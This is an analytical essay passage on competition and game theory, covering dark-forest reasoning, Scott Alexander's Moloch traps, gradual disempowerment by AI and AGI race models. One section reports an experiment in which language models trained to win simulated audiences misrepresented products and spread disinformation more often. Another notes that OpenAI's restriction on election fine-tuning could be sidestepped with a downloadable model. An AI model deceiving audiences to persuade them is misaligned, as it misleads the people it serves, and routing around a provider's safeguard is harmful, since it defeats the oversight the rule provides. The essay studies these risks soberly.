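The calculation assumes that the victim of a betrayal survives to punish it, so early exchanges would have to be small enough that no single betrayal could be fatal. A civilisation might also signal goodwill by making a sacrifice. In Ou's model, such a signal proves goodwill if sending it is worthwhile for a peaceful civilisation but not for a hostile one. Irreversible disarmament might qualify, if distant civilisations could observe it.

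Kiona Smith's *This is What Game Theory Tells Us About Messaging Aliens* reports a model by psychologists Ilan Fischer and Shacked Avrashi that recommends revealing very little to aliens at first. Aliens who know little about humans are more likely to assume that humans resemble them, and so more likely to cooperate. If that assumption is wrong, though, they may stop cooperating as they learn more about humans.

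### What happens to everyone's options

Silence looks like a good way for a single civilisation to preserve option value, because it can broadcast later but can't take a signal back. But if everyone is silent, waiting doesn't reveal whether the neighbours are peaceful, though civilisations do see others die. In Ou's second simulation, civilisations began by believing that a discovered civilisation had a 0.5% chance of being destroyed, and those in hiding had typically raised that estimate to 13%. Each could break its silence at any time, but had less and less reason to. Silence can therefore become a form of lock-in, because the exchanges that might have led to cooperation never begin.

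A strike ends the target's future, along with anything the attacker might have learned from it or gained by trading with it. It is also irreversible, and the attacker makes it knowing very little about the target. In the same simulation, typically only 13% of newcomers survived their first hundred steps. When Ou fixed all civilisations at the same level of capability, only the hostile ones struck first, and 87% of newcomers survived.

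### Do rival AI projects fit the premises?

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses Fearon's commitment problem to argue that preemptive war is a significant risk before any state builds superintelligent AI. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same reasoning to conflict between humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power. Such systems could suddenly become more capable, so neither side could rely on a bargain based on the two sides' current strength. Goldstein suggests capping increases in AI capabilities.

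*A Dark Forest of ASIs* (Continuations, 2025) raises the hope that many superintelligent systems would restrain each other. Each would avoid gathering enough resources to attract attention, for fear that the others would attack it. The post compares this to nuclear deterrence, but that depended on each superpower knowing that the other could retaliate. Systems that hide from each other would have only a general fear of unknown rivals, and people would find it hard to monitor them.

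The premise about sudden shifts in power is the one that best fits governments and companies. If a state expects AI to give a rival a permanent advantage, it faces the problem Powell describes. The other premises fit much less well. The main competitors know who their rivals are, can exchange messages in seconds, and can meet as often as they like. A nuclear-armed state could still retaliate after an attack on its data centres. The situation is therefore closer to Jervis's security dilemma than to a dark forest. It would become more like a dark forest if states could hide their progress, or could easily sabotage a rival's project without being identified.

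## What does the Moloch account claim, and can competition use up what people value?

A first strike in a dark forest destroys a civilisation's options at once, but competition can also wear them away slowly, without any attack. The best-known account of how this happens is *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Its title comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, which blames the miseries of modern life on Moloch, a biblical god whose worshippers sacrificed their children. Alexander uses the name for systems that persist although almost everyone in them would prefer something else. He argues that talking about such a system as if it were a person makes it easier to notice that nobody is running it.

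His main idea is the multipolar trap, in which many parties compete and one discovers that sacrificing something they all value makes it more competitive. The others must then do the same or lose their place to those that do. Once they have all made the sacrifice, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but the thing they valued is gone.

### Fish farms and rats

One of Alexander's fourteen examples is a prisoner's dilemma among 1,000 fish farms that share a lake, each with a different owner. In clean water a farm would earn $1,000 a month, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so if nobody filters their waste, all the profits disappear. A filter costs $300 a month. If every owner runs one, each farm earns $700. If one owner then disconnects his, he saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699.

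The fish farmers make a decision, but in another example nobody has to. A few rats land on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. Their numbers grow until the island can't feed any more, and after that some rats starve in every generation. Families that give up art to look for food lose slightly fewer members than the rest. After enough generations no rat makes art, and any family that tries to revive it dies out. Rats that limit their offspring or try to save the island's nuts for later also die out.

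The rats' competition differs from a race in two ways. It has no finish line, whereas the pressure in a race often eases once somebody has won. It also works through selection, with families that have more competitive habits becoming more numerous whatever anyone intends, while a race works through the choices of parties who speed up because each wants to arrive first. Explaining the problem to the rats would not help unless they could also restrain those who ignored the explanation.

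Some of Alexander's cases have little to do with selection. He imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and must kill anyone who refuses, complains or fails to enforce the rule. Everyone obeys because they expect the others to enforce it. But shocking oneself brings no competitive advantage, so the situation is closer to an assurance game, and people could escape by learning that the others want to stop too. Critics of the essay point out that people would probably start by confiding in their families. Sharing their preferences would not help the fish farmers, who already know that they all want clean water.

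### How fast does selection work?

Take two equally large groups that each earn a return of 3% a year on what they own. The first reinvests everything and grows at 3%. The second spends a sixth of its return on things that do not help it compete, such as art and leisure, and grows at 2.5%. If growth is continuous, then after *t* years the second group's size as a fraction of the first's is

e^(−0.005*t*)

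The ratio of the second group's share to the first's therefore halves about every 139 years. After 1,000 years it is e^(−5), or 0.0067, and the second group holds about 0.7% of the total. With a gap of only a tenth of a percentage point, reaching the same share would take 5,000 years.

Growing at 2.5% for 1,000 years would make the second group 72 billion times as large, so it has not become poorer. Its share fell because the total grew even more. Whether that matters depends on whether the groups need the same scarce things. If they were competing for a fixed amount of land, the second group would have gone from holding half of it to holding 0.7%. No economy on Earth could grow 72-billion-fold, so competition that lasted this long would eventually be over fixed resources.

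The calculation also assumes that nobody switches groups. If one in a thousand members of the faster group took up the slower group's way of life each year, bringing their property with them, the slower group's share would stop falling at 20%. In general, the share settles at the yearly switching rate divided by the gap in growth rates, as long as the switching rate is smaller than the gap.

Alexander gives a real example of this. Quiverfull, a Christian movement that encourages very large families, calculated that it could grow from 2% of the population to half within three generations if each of its couples had eight children and every other couple had two. But by the movement's own account, about 80% of children from very religious homes leave the church as adults. If Quiverfull's children left at that rate, each generation would be a fifth smaller than the one before, and after three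 generations Quiverfull would be less than 1% of the population.

Selection uses up a value only if the parties that abandon it grow faster and reliably pass on their habits. Families and firms pass on their habits poorly, but software can copy itself exactly, so a population of competing programs would fit the model much better.

### What has kept the traps in check

Alexander gives four reasons why most people do not live like the rats. One is that resources are sometimes abundant. He compares the present to the period after a dead whale sinks to the ocean floor, when the animals that find it have more than they can eat. Such a period ends when the population catches up, and a technology that makes new workers quickly could end the present one soon.

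Physical limits also restrain competition. A slave owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them, so beyond some point cruelty reduces his profit. Similarly, the nine months of pregnancy limit how fast even the most zealous sect can have children. Technology can remove limits like these, most obviously by replacing the worker with a machine that doesn't need food or sleep.

The third reason is that many competitions reward parties for giving people what they want. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to produce coffee that Americans will buy and offer wages that Ethiopians will accept. Alexander thinks this protection is fragile. If a new pesticide raises yields but makes customers ill without their knowing why, plantations that use it will outcompete those that don't. If a robot can pick coffee more cheaply than a person, the plantation no longer has a reason to care what its former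 workers want.

Finally, people can coordinate through laws, guilds, friendships and social disapproval, which change people's incentives. Technology makes it easier to organise, but it also makes propaganda more effective and allows transactions that no government can trace. Alexander concludes that only a single power that stood above all competitors and shared human values could end the traps permanently, but this remedy has obvious dangers.

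The historical record gives his pessimism little support so far. Since the Industrial Revolution, output has grown faster than population, and women in rich countries now have fewer than two children on average, the opposite of what happened to the rats. This could be a lasting escape or an unusually long period of temporary abundance. Two centuries is too short a time to tell, because in the growth example the slower group would still hold 27% of the total by then.

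### When can people get out of a trap?

Some critics argue that Alexander assumes people are too selfish, and that traps would mostly disappear if people were 95% selfish instead of completely so. In the fish farm example, whether this is true depends on the cost of the filter. If an owner values a dollar earned by another farm at five cents, running his filter is worth about $51 a month to him. That would be enough if the filter cost $50, but it costs $300, so he would have to value his neighbours' dollars at about 30 cents each.

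Even then, the generous owner earns $300 a month less than a neighbour without a filter. A little altruism can solve the game, but generosity will become rarer if the more profitable farms gradually buy up the others, unless the generous owners can keep those without filters from profiting.

Critics also object that real markets are rarely as ruthless as textbook markets. Rivals can merge, as PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com did in 2000, when both feared that a financial crash would ruin them before either had won. Firms that earn comfortable profits can afford to treat people well, though nothing forces them to. But relieving competitors of competitive pressure can be bad for everybody else, as when a cartel benefits its members, usually at their customers' expense.

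A better reason for hope is that a village or a firm can foresee a shortage and prepare for it, which evolution cannot do. Foresight is useful only if people can act on it together, and the best evidence that they can comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom examined communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems without a central authority or full private ownership. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the common summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Winter fodder came from private land, so neighbours could easily judge how many cows each family could send. A local official fined those who sent too many and kept half of each fine.

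Such arrangements tended to last where it was clear who could use the resource, the users could change the rules, and monitors answered to them. Penalties usually started small and rose with repeated offences. The fish farms could copy this. An owner who disconnects his filter gains $299 a month, so if inspectors catch an offender in one month out of four, a fine of $1,200 would deter him. Because the agreement is worth $700 a month to each farm, the owners could easily pay for the inspectors.

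Fines also counteract selection for cheating, which altruism alone does not, because they leave the cheat earning less than his neighbours. But Ostrom looked for institutions that had endured, and those she described as long-lasting were all at least a century old. They show that self-government is possible, but not how often it succeeds. She also described failures, including groundwater basins in California where users kept pumping too much. Her remedy requires a group that can exclude outsiders and monitor its members. Competitors spread across the world, or across space, may be unable to do either.

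### The same argument on the largest scale

Ten years before Alexander, *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) considered what selection might do to humanity. Bostrom imagined minds becoming software that can copy and edit itself. In one scenario, these minds hand over more and more of their mental work to specialised modules, because the modules do each job better. Eventually nothing is left that has experiences, though the economy keeps growing. In another, minds survive but never play, since humour, music and friendship take time and no longer help anyone compete.

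Bostrom suggests that people may value some of these activities partly because they display abilities that are hard to fake. If so, the activities could survive competition for as long as they helped people judge one another, but a direct test of a mind's abilities might do that using fewer resources. He presents the scenarios as possibilities rather than forecasts, to challenge the assumption that evolution tends towards things worth having.

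The economist Robin Hanson worked out a more exact version for the settlement of space. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, assumed that colonists have varied aims, that colonies make their own decisions, and that an unclaimed star belongs to whoever reaches it first. Each colony builds up resources and then launches "seeds" towards other stars. If *R* is its resources, *C* is what a seed costs, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey, the number of new colonies it can expect to found at the frontier is

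*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

If colonies at the frontier each start ten new ones on average, one of them could launch its seeds sooner, or build faster ones, and settle for starting only five. Its descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. Others could then overtake them in the same way, until *G* had fallen to one and no colony could go any faster without dying out. The colonists would then have given up all their growth for speed, and almost all their seeds would perish on the way. This resembles rent equalisation in the preemption games, where competition to be first uses up the extra value of being first.

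Despite the paper's title, Hanson's colonists leave some resources unburned. He compares them to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched, because resources that support only slow growth are no use to colonists in a hurry. Colonists with other aims might follow later and use what remains. Hanson thinks leaving out these slower waves is perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. But even at 79% of the first wave's speed, a second wave would have covered only half as much volume at any given time.

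In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a message to an online discussion, Hanson (1998) explained why it would be hard for the colonists to agree on rules, as the villagers of Törbel did. Rules that protect unclaimed stars would slow the frontier down, so anyone who broke them could get ahead, and the resources needed to catch the offender would grow roughly exponentially with the size of the lead. Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If catching offenders is as hard as he thinks, that era would have to come before the settlers set out.

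Selection also needs many generations. *Space races*, a later analysis of how fast a civilisation could spread, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection has many chances to act. If settlers instead sent probes directly to very distant galaxies, there would be few generations, and the first settlers' values would have a better chance of surviving.

### Can patient competitors keep their values for later?

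Another reply accepts that competition is fierce but denies that it has to change what people value. A group that loves art can put it off. In the growth example, the second group could reinvest everything for 1,000 years and only then start spending a sixth of its return. It would by then own about 148 times as much as if it had spent a sixth all along. In space, settlers who want star systems full of happy people could spread as fast as settlers who want only to spread, and attend to happiness once the frontier had moved on. The wildfire of colonization that Hanson describes leaves behind the slow-burning resources they would need. His model even favours patience, because colonists who keep up with the wave are willing to wait any length of time for an investment that also keeps up with it.

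This reply works if there is eventually a safe time to stop competing. Like a firm with an option to invest, a group that delays spending needs a credible right to act later. If faster rivals can always take what a slower group owns, that group can never safely start spending. Stopping would be safe if property were secure, if defenders had a strong advantage, or if distances were too great for anyone to turn back and attack.

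The group must also keep its values while it waits. If one member in a thousand abandoned them each year and nobody new adopted them, only 37% would still hold them after 1,000 years. People might come to prefer the habits that made them competitive, and those who had never seen any art might not miss it. Software that copies itself exactly could avoid this drift, so the technology that makes selection more effective might also make it safer to wait.

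Some values cannot be postponed. People who are alive now would gain nothing from leisure a thousand years later. In Bostrom's first scenario, the competitors give up consciousness, so nobody would be left to notice that the wait was over or to enjoy the result.

### Could people lose their influence to AI gradually?

The most developed recent version of the argument is about AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if AI improved only step by step and no AI system ever tried to seize power. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to do the work. An economy with no healthy, educated workers would collapse, and so would a state with no taxpayers or soldiers. If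 AI can do this work, institutions will no longer depend on people in this way, and people's deliberate efforts to steer them will also become weaker.

The problem in Alexander's coffee plantation example can also arise across a whole economy. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. People can buy coffee mainly because they are paid for their work. As AI improves, a firm that insists on close human supervision may lose business to one that does not. Workers have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI may soon take over, which makes employers more dependent on AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that employing people brings taxes and safety rules that mostly do not apply to AI.

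They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. For example, if their share of income fell from 100% to 10% while the economy grew twentyfold, they would be twice as rich. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems or their owners outbid people for land, energy and materials, until many people cannot afford necessities. These outcomes correspond to the two readings of the growth example, in which there is either room for everyone to expand or a fixed amount to share.

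Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay prosperous for a time by owning AI systems, or by having governments tax and redistribute the profits, but they doubt that people could protect either arrangement. Firms that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less need to keep its citizens content. The institutions that might correct one another are therefore all under pressure themselves. This is the most original part of their argument and also the hardest to test, because it depends on how several slow processes reinforce each other. Redistribution is most likely to last if people secure it while governments still depend on them.

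*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. The argument does not require this, since a ten-year pause would only postpone the problem. A permanent ceiling on progress would answer the argument, but only if it left AI unable to replace most human work at a competitive price.

In this account, competition affects firms in two ways. It rewards firms that choose to replace people, and it selects against firms that refuse by driving them out of the market. A law requiring human supervision in every country could address both effects, but a law in only one country might not if firms elsewhere could undercut those that obeyed it.

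### An experiment with competing language models

Alexander's argument about the pesticide depends on a gap between winning customers and serving them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training AI to win an audience creates such a gap. They had two small language models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. The models were instructed to stay truthful.

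For each product, candidate or article, a language model wrote two versions. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who explained their reactions and voted for the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the first model to write more like the winning versions. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each version.

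They tested the trained models on 1,024 new items for each task. In direct contests with its untrained self, a model trained with text feedback won between 0.5 and 7.5 percentage points more often than the 50% that chance would give. GPT-4o then checked the messages for deceptive or harmful content. The table gives the share of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback:

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
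|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. The lies were often small. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material, and a post about a bombing raised the death toll from 78 to 80. The experiment's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, refers to Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Llama's posts became more accurate with the same training.

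The gain in persuasiveness extended from simulated people to real ones. When El and Zou showed human participants pairs of pitches, the participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. People who checked 100 messages mostly agreed with GPT-4o about which were deceptive or harmful, though GPT-4o missed some of the harmful encouragement.

The increase in bad behaviour was less robust. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by demographic facts, such as age and income, instead of biographies. The models again became more persuasive. Averaged across models and training methods, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% and populist rhetoric by 19%, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change and harmful encouragement fell by 6%. Their conclusion that competition "consistently erodes alignment" is therefore too strong, although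 the increases in misrepresentation and populist rhetoric support a weaker version of it.

Competition also may not have caused all of the harm. With the original audience, Qwen's sales pitches became barely more persuasive, yet the model misrepresented products more often. Some of the change may be a side effect of retraining, and a comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages would help to separate that from the effect of competition. The simulated customers could not look up a product or return it, whereas real customers can punish a seller who lies. El and Zou tested whether deception can help to win an audience. They did not test whether selection would then drive honest sellers out, and no company in the experiment went out of business for being honest.

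El and Zou encountered one attempt at coordination. When they tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job because the company does not allow training on election material. It had no similar restriction for sales or social media. The election rule binds only OpenAI's customers, so a campaign that wanted to avoid it could use a downloadable model, as El and Zou did.

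## Does the threat of a shared disaster stop a race?

In a race to build a dangerous technology, unlike the market and patent races described earlier, one party's failure could harm everyone, including those that held back. Economists and philosophers have recently modelled whether the prospect of a large enough disaster would slow the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace people in most mental work, and their conclusions conflict. Most find that a worse disaster can make restraint possible, but one influential argument holds that the severity of the disaster has no effect on when the parties act.

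### How the disaster can drop out of the calculation

That argument comes from Tan, who considers two parties that could each deploy an AGI. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deployment, *D* the loss that each party suffers in a disaster, π the chance that the system is safe, and *S* the follower's share of the prize. Once one party has deployed, the two can expect:

- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
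- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same for both, because holding back gives no protection against a rival's mistake. Tan then asks how large the prize must be before a party would rather lead than follow. Setting the two payoffs equal makes the disaster term cancel, which leaves

*V* = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

Above this value each party wants to deploy before the other, however terrible the disaster would be. The disaster does affect whether deployment is worthwhile. The leader breaks even when its own payoff reaches zero, at

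*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π)

If deployment costs 1, the chance of safety is 50% and the follower gets no share, the formulas give these values:

| Size of the disaster | Prize at which leading beats following | Prize at which the leader breaks even | Prize at which the two parties together break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 12 | 22 |
| 100 | 2 | 102 | 202 |

When the prize is above 2 but below the leader's break-even point, a party would rather lead than follow, even though leading leaves it worse off than if nobody had deployed. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster grows. The values in the last column are higher still because they include the rival's losses, which the leader ignores. Even a party that waited until deployment paid for itself would therefore act too early for the two parties together.

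A worse disaster can also speed up the race if each party thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose a party puts its own chance of safety at 50% and its rival's at 45%. It then has another reason to lead, which is to prevent the rival from deploying something more dangerous. Tan calls this the saviour premium. With a disaster of size 10, the prize above which leading is better than following falls from 2 to 1. With a disaster of size 20, it falls to zero, so the party would go first even with nothing to win. Both parties may believe their own system is safer, although at most one of them can be right.

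Parties also race at a loss in other models. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that firms do so once the market is large enough.

### What if the rival would wait too?

Tan's algebra is correct, but it compares leading only with following, and the parties might both wait instead. With a prize of 6 and a disaster of 10, leading yields 3 − 5 − 1 = −3, and following yields −5. Tan's formulas give no payoff for mutual waiting, but the break-even test implicitly values not deploying at 0. If mutual waiting is worth 0, and a coin toss decides who leads when both try to deploy, the game becomes:

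| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −5, −3 |
| **A deploys** | −3, −5 | −4, −4 |

This is an assurance game. A party certain that its rival will deploy should deploy first, as Tan concludes, but one that trusts its rival to wait does better by waiting. A should wait as long as it thinks B is less than 75% likely to deploy. If the disaster's size is 100 instead of 10, that threshold rises to 98%. So the size of the disaster matters a great deal to a party with any doubt about what its rival will do.

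The size of the disaster also determines which game the parties are playing. With the prize still at 6, a disaster below 2 makes the game a deadlock, because both parties would rather both race than both wait. Between 2 and 4 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 4 it is an assurance game.

Tan leaves out mutual waiting on the grounds that the race has already begun, so each party should expect the other to keep going. Many people in such a race may think this way. But in this example the rival is also heading for a loss, and would also prefer to stop if it expected the other side to stop. The expectation that everyone will race can be self-fulfilling even though the payoffs don't make a race inevitable.

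The same issue arises in Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons, where *V* is what a state gains from a successful first strike and π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate. With the numbers used above, a first strike becomes attractive only once the prize reaches 12 for a disaster of 10, or 102 for a disaster of 100, so a worse war does deter attack. Tan says the two cases differ because a nuclear power can strike back, whereas the loser of an AGI race would be powerless. In the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, written for policymakers, Tan applies the argument to Washington and Beijing, each of which might launch an unsafe system just to stop the other from deploying first.

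But the nuclear formula is the same as the break-even formula for AGI when the follower gets no share. The results differ because Tan values waiting differently in the two cases. In the nuclear case, the other side leaves a patient state alone, so waiting is worth about zero. In the AGI case, the other side deploys, so waiting is worth the follower's payoff. The loser's inability to strike back is a good reason to expect a more tempting prize, but it does not by itself show that a rival will accept a 50% chance of ruin to get it.

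Waiting could also be worth more than zero if both parties do it, because Tan assumes that more research time raises the chance of safety. If both waited until that chance reached 90%, leading would yield 3.4 and following −1, an average of 1.2 before any discount for delay. If reaching 50% took five years, Tan's formula for safety research implies that reaching 90% would take nearly twelve more. Tan leaves valuing this option to future research, which is a large omission in an argument about whether to wait.

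An agreement to wait would become harder to keep before the work was finished. In the example, the leader breaks even once the chance of safety reaches about 69%, but the two parties together break even only at about 81%. Between those points, a party could gain by deploying early at the other's expense. Tan expects a similar problem even with perfect monitoring. A party that sees its rival is years from deployment has no need to hurry, but one that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system.

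Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, such as by imposing liability or making the winner share the prize. But if both parties can wait, a warning that raised their estimates of *D* from 3 to 10 would turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. They might still race, but an agreement to stop would then hold without penalties.

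### When a larger disaster makes restraint stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, includes mutual restraint in its model from the start. Two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating, which compromises safety. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected loss of *c*.

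Suppose arriving first is worth 100 and arriving second is worth 20. Countries that move at the same pace are equally likely to win, and a country that holds back while the other accelerates has a 25% chance. The expected payoffs are then:

| | B holds back | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 60, 60 | 40 − *c*, 80 − *c* |
| **A accelerates** | 80 − *c*, 40 − *c* | 60 − *c*, 60 − *c* |

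If B accelerates, A gains 20 by accelerating too, whatever the value of *c*, because *c* appears in both of A's possible payoffs and cancels out (Tan's cancellation). But if B holds back, A would bring the disaster risk on itself by accelerating, so it gains only 20 − *c*. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is below 20 and an assurance game when *c* is above 20. In general, the threshold for *c* is the difference in value between first and second place, multiplied by how far a cautious country's chance of winning falls below one half.

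Above that line, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will also hold back is greater than 20/*c*. For a disaster of 30 this is 67%, but for a disaster of 1,000 it is only 2%. Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large the disaster is, so danger makes restraint easier to agree on but doesn't guarantee it.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with a fixed chance of AGI arriving in each. Until it arrives, countries earn money from less advanced AI. If the chance is 10% per round and a country that accelerates alone earns an extra 1 in every round of waiting, *c* must exceed 29 instead of 20 for restraint to be stable. If holding back is instead more profitable by 1 per round, the threshold falls to 11. Commercial profits before AGI can therefore determine whether restraint is stable, even when they are tiny compared with the final prize.

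Abraham and colleagues assume that a single accelerating country causes the whole expected loss, so a second one makes matters no worse. This assumption does much to keep mutual acceleration stable. If two accelerating countries caused twice the loss of one, the disaster would no longer cancel completely, and in the example any *c* above 20 would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. They mention this kind of change as a possible extension of their work.

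A later RAND model, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), supports a similar conclusion. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Root finds that adding existential risks that build up over time could make cooperation possible.

Roussel and colleagues obtain a stronger result. In their model, a state that races to build superintelligence and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of it, while a state that pauses takes no such risk. They base the 15% loosely on expert surveys, in which 38% to 51% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. They measure the harm from losing control on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

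For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, the formulas give three ranges for the harm from losing control. If the harm is below about 1.6, both states race. From 1.6 to 8.9, they are in an assurance game, where each should pause only if its rival does. Above 8.9, each should pause even if its rival continues, a situation that never arises in the model of Abraham and colleagues.

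The reason is that a state that pauses can still win. Roussel and colleagues treat a pause as maximum attention to safety, which slows a state's programme without ending it. Against a racing rival, the pausing state still has an 18% chance of finishing first, and if it does, there is no disaster. Pausing thus reduces the shared risk from 15% to about 12%. When the disaster is bad enough, that reduction is worth more to the state than the better chance of winning it would get by racing. If a pause meant stopping work altogether, the state could not win, and pausing would not reduce the risk. Against a racing rival, the disaster would then be equally likely whether the state paused or raced, so it would not affect the choice, just as in Tan's model.

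The two states may also differ in strength. For example, the leader might win 88% of the time if both behaved alike. In that case, if the harm from losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses but the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. Above 3.6, the only equilibrium is for both to pause. Evenly matched states can sustain a pause once the harm reaches 1.6, but the pause depends on trust until the harm reaches 8.9.

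Governments act on the risks they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, citing public statements by scientists, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show that any government now considers the danger great enough to cross one of these thresholds.

### If stopping is permanent, will a rival follow?

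In all the models so far, a party chooses between speed and caution, but the models mostly leave out how its rival learns of that choice. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why such coordination is difficult.

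In the model, two firms keep improving a technology until each decides to stop for good. Until both have stopped, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. That risk depends only on how advanced the leading firm is. Each firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's.

A firm that expects its rival to stop developing gains from another year of development if its profits would grow by a larger percentage than that year's risk of losing everything. Eventually the risk catches up with the growth in profits. If firms can see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes past this point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and want to stop too. The shared disaster therefore still matters to each firm's decision, since one firm's restraint changes what the other does. A higher risk makes both firms stop sooner.

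Firms may still stop very late, even when a disaster would hit all of them. If another year of work would raise profits by 10%, they continue until the yearly risk of disaster is about 10%, because all they stand to lose is their own profits. Rivalry can make them stop even later. In one example, progress increases a firm's prize by 30% a year, and the disaster rate starts at 20% a year and rises by about half each year. If the firms always split the market evenly, they stop after one year. If the more advanced firm wins a larger share, the leader stops after 1.9 to 3.5 years, when the disaster rate is between 43% and 80% a year.

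Stopping is harder if a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. Until the rival finds out, the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger continues. Each firm would therefore rather stop second, and both may continue past the safe point while waiting for the other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the delay is short enough, this overshoot is small and shrinks as the delay gets shorter. If the delay is too long, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes.

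How slowly news must travel before endless racing becomes an equilibrium depends on the danger. In another example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 25%, and it discounts the future at 10%. A year of racing carries a 63% chance of ruin. News would have to take more than 15 years on average to make endless racing an equilibrium. When ruin is this likely, stopping alone is worthwhile even if the rival responds late, provided it does respond.

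### Why better monitoring can make cooperation harder

A firm may not be sure that its rival would ever respond. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add the possibility that a firm is of a type that never stops, whatever the danger. In the example above, with an average delay of two years before a firm learns that its rival has stopped, their formulas give three ranges:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What two willing firms do |
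|---|---|
| Below 9% | They always race until disaster strikes |
| 9% to 17% | They may stop at once, or race until disaster strikes |
| Above 17% | They may stop at once, and endless racing becomes less likely as trust grows |

If each firm thinks the chance is 50%, two firms that are both willing to stop will race to disaster at most about 4% of the time. The firms need so little trust to cooperate because the danger is so great. If a year of racing carried a 45% chance of disaster instead of 63%, they would always race unless trust exceeded 38%.

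When firms can learn sooner that a rival has stopped, stopping first becomes more attractive, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But faster news also weakens an agreement to stop on the same day. It is safer for each firm to break the agreement and continue until it has proof that the other has stopped, and the sooner that proof arrives, the less the firm loses by waiting. If both firms wait, neither stops.

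Suppose there is about an 8% chance that the rival is willing to stop. If news takes more than 2.3 years on average, the firms can sustain an agreement to stop together. If monitoring improves so that news takes between seven months and 2.3 years, the agreement collapses and they always race. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below seven months, which makes restraint possible again.

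This is a reason for caution about half-built monitoring systems, but only in a narrow range of cases. In the example, better monitoring can do this kind of harm only if the chance that the rival is willing to stop is between about 7% and 12%. Firms that trust their rival more than that do not lose their ability to stop as monitoring improves.

A more troubling exception arises if the danger continues after development ends, as it might if a company stopped improving its systems but millions of copies remained in use. Fudenberg and Koh show that the decision to stop then depends on how much further development would add to the existing risk, and on how much the firm still has to lose. Suppose a firm discounts the future at 5% a year, and another year of development would permanently raise the yearly risk of disaster by one percentage point. If the yearly risk is already 5%, the firm stops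 unless development would raise its profits by more than 10%. If the risk is already 15%, a 5% gain is enough to keep it going. A higher existing risk therefore prolongs the race, because firms that already expect ruin have less to lose.

### Can rivals slow down and keep the option to resume?

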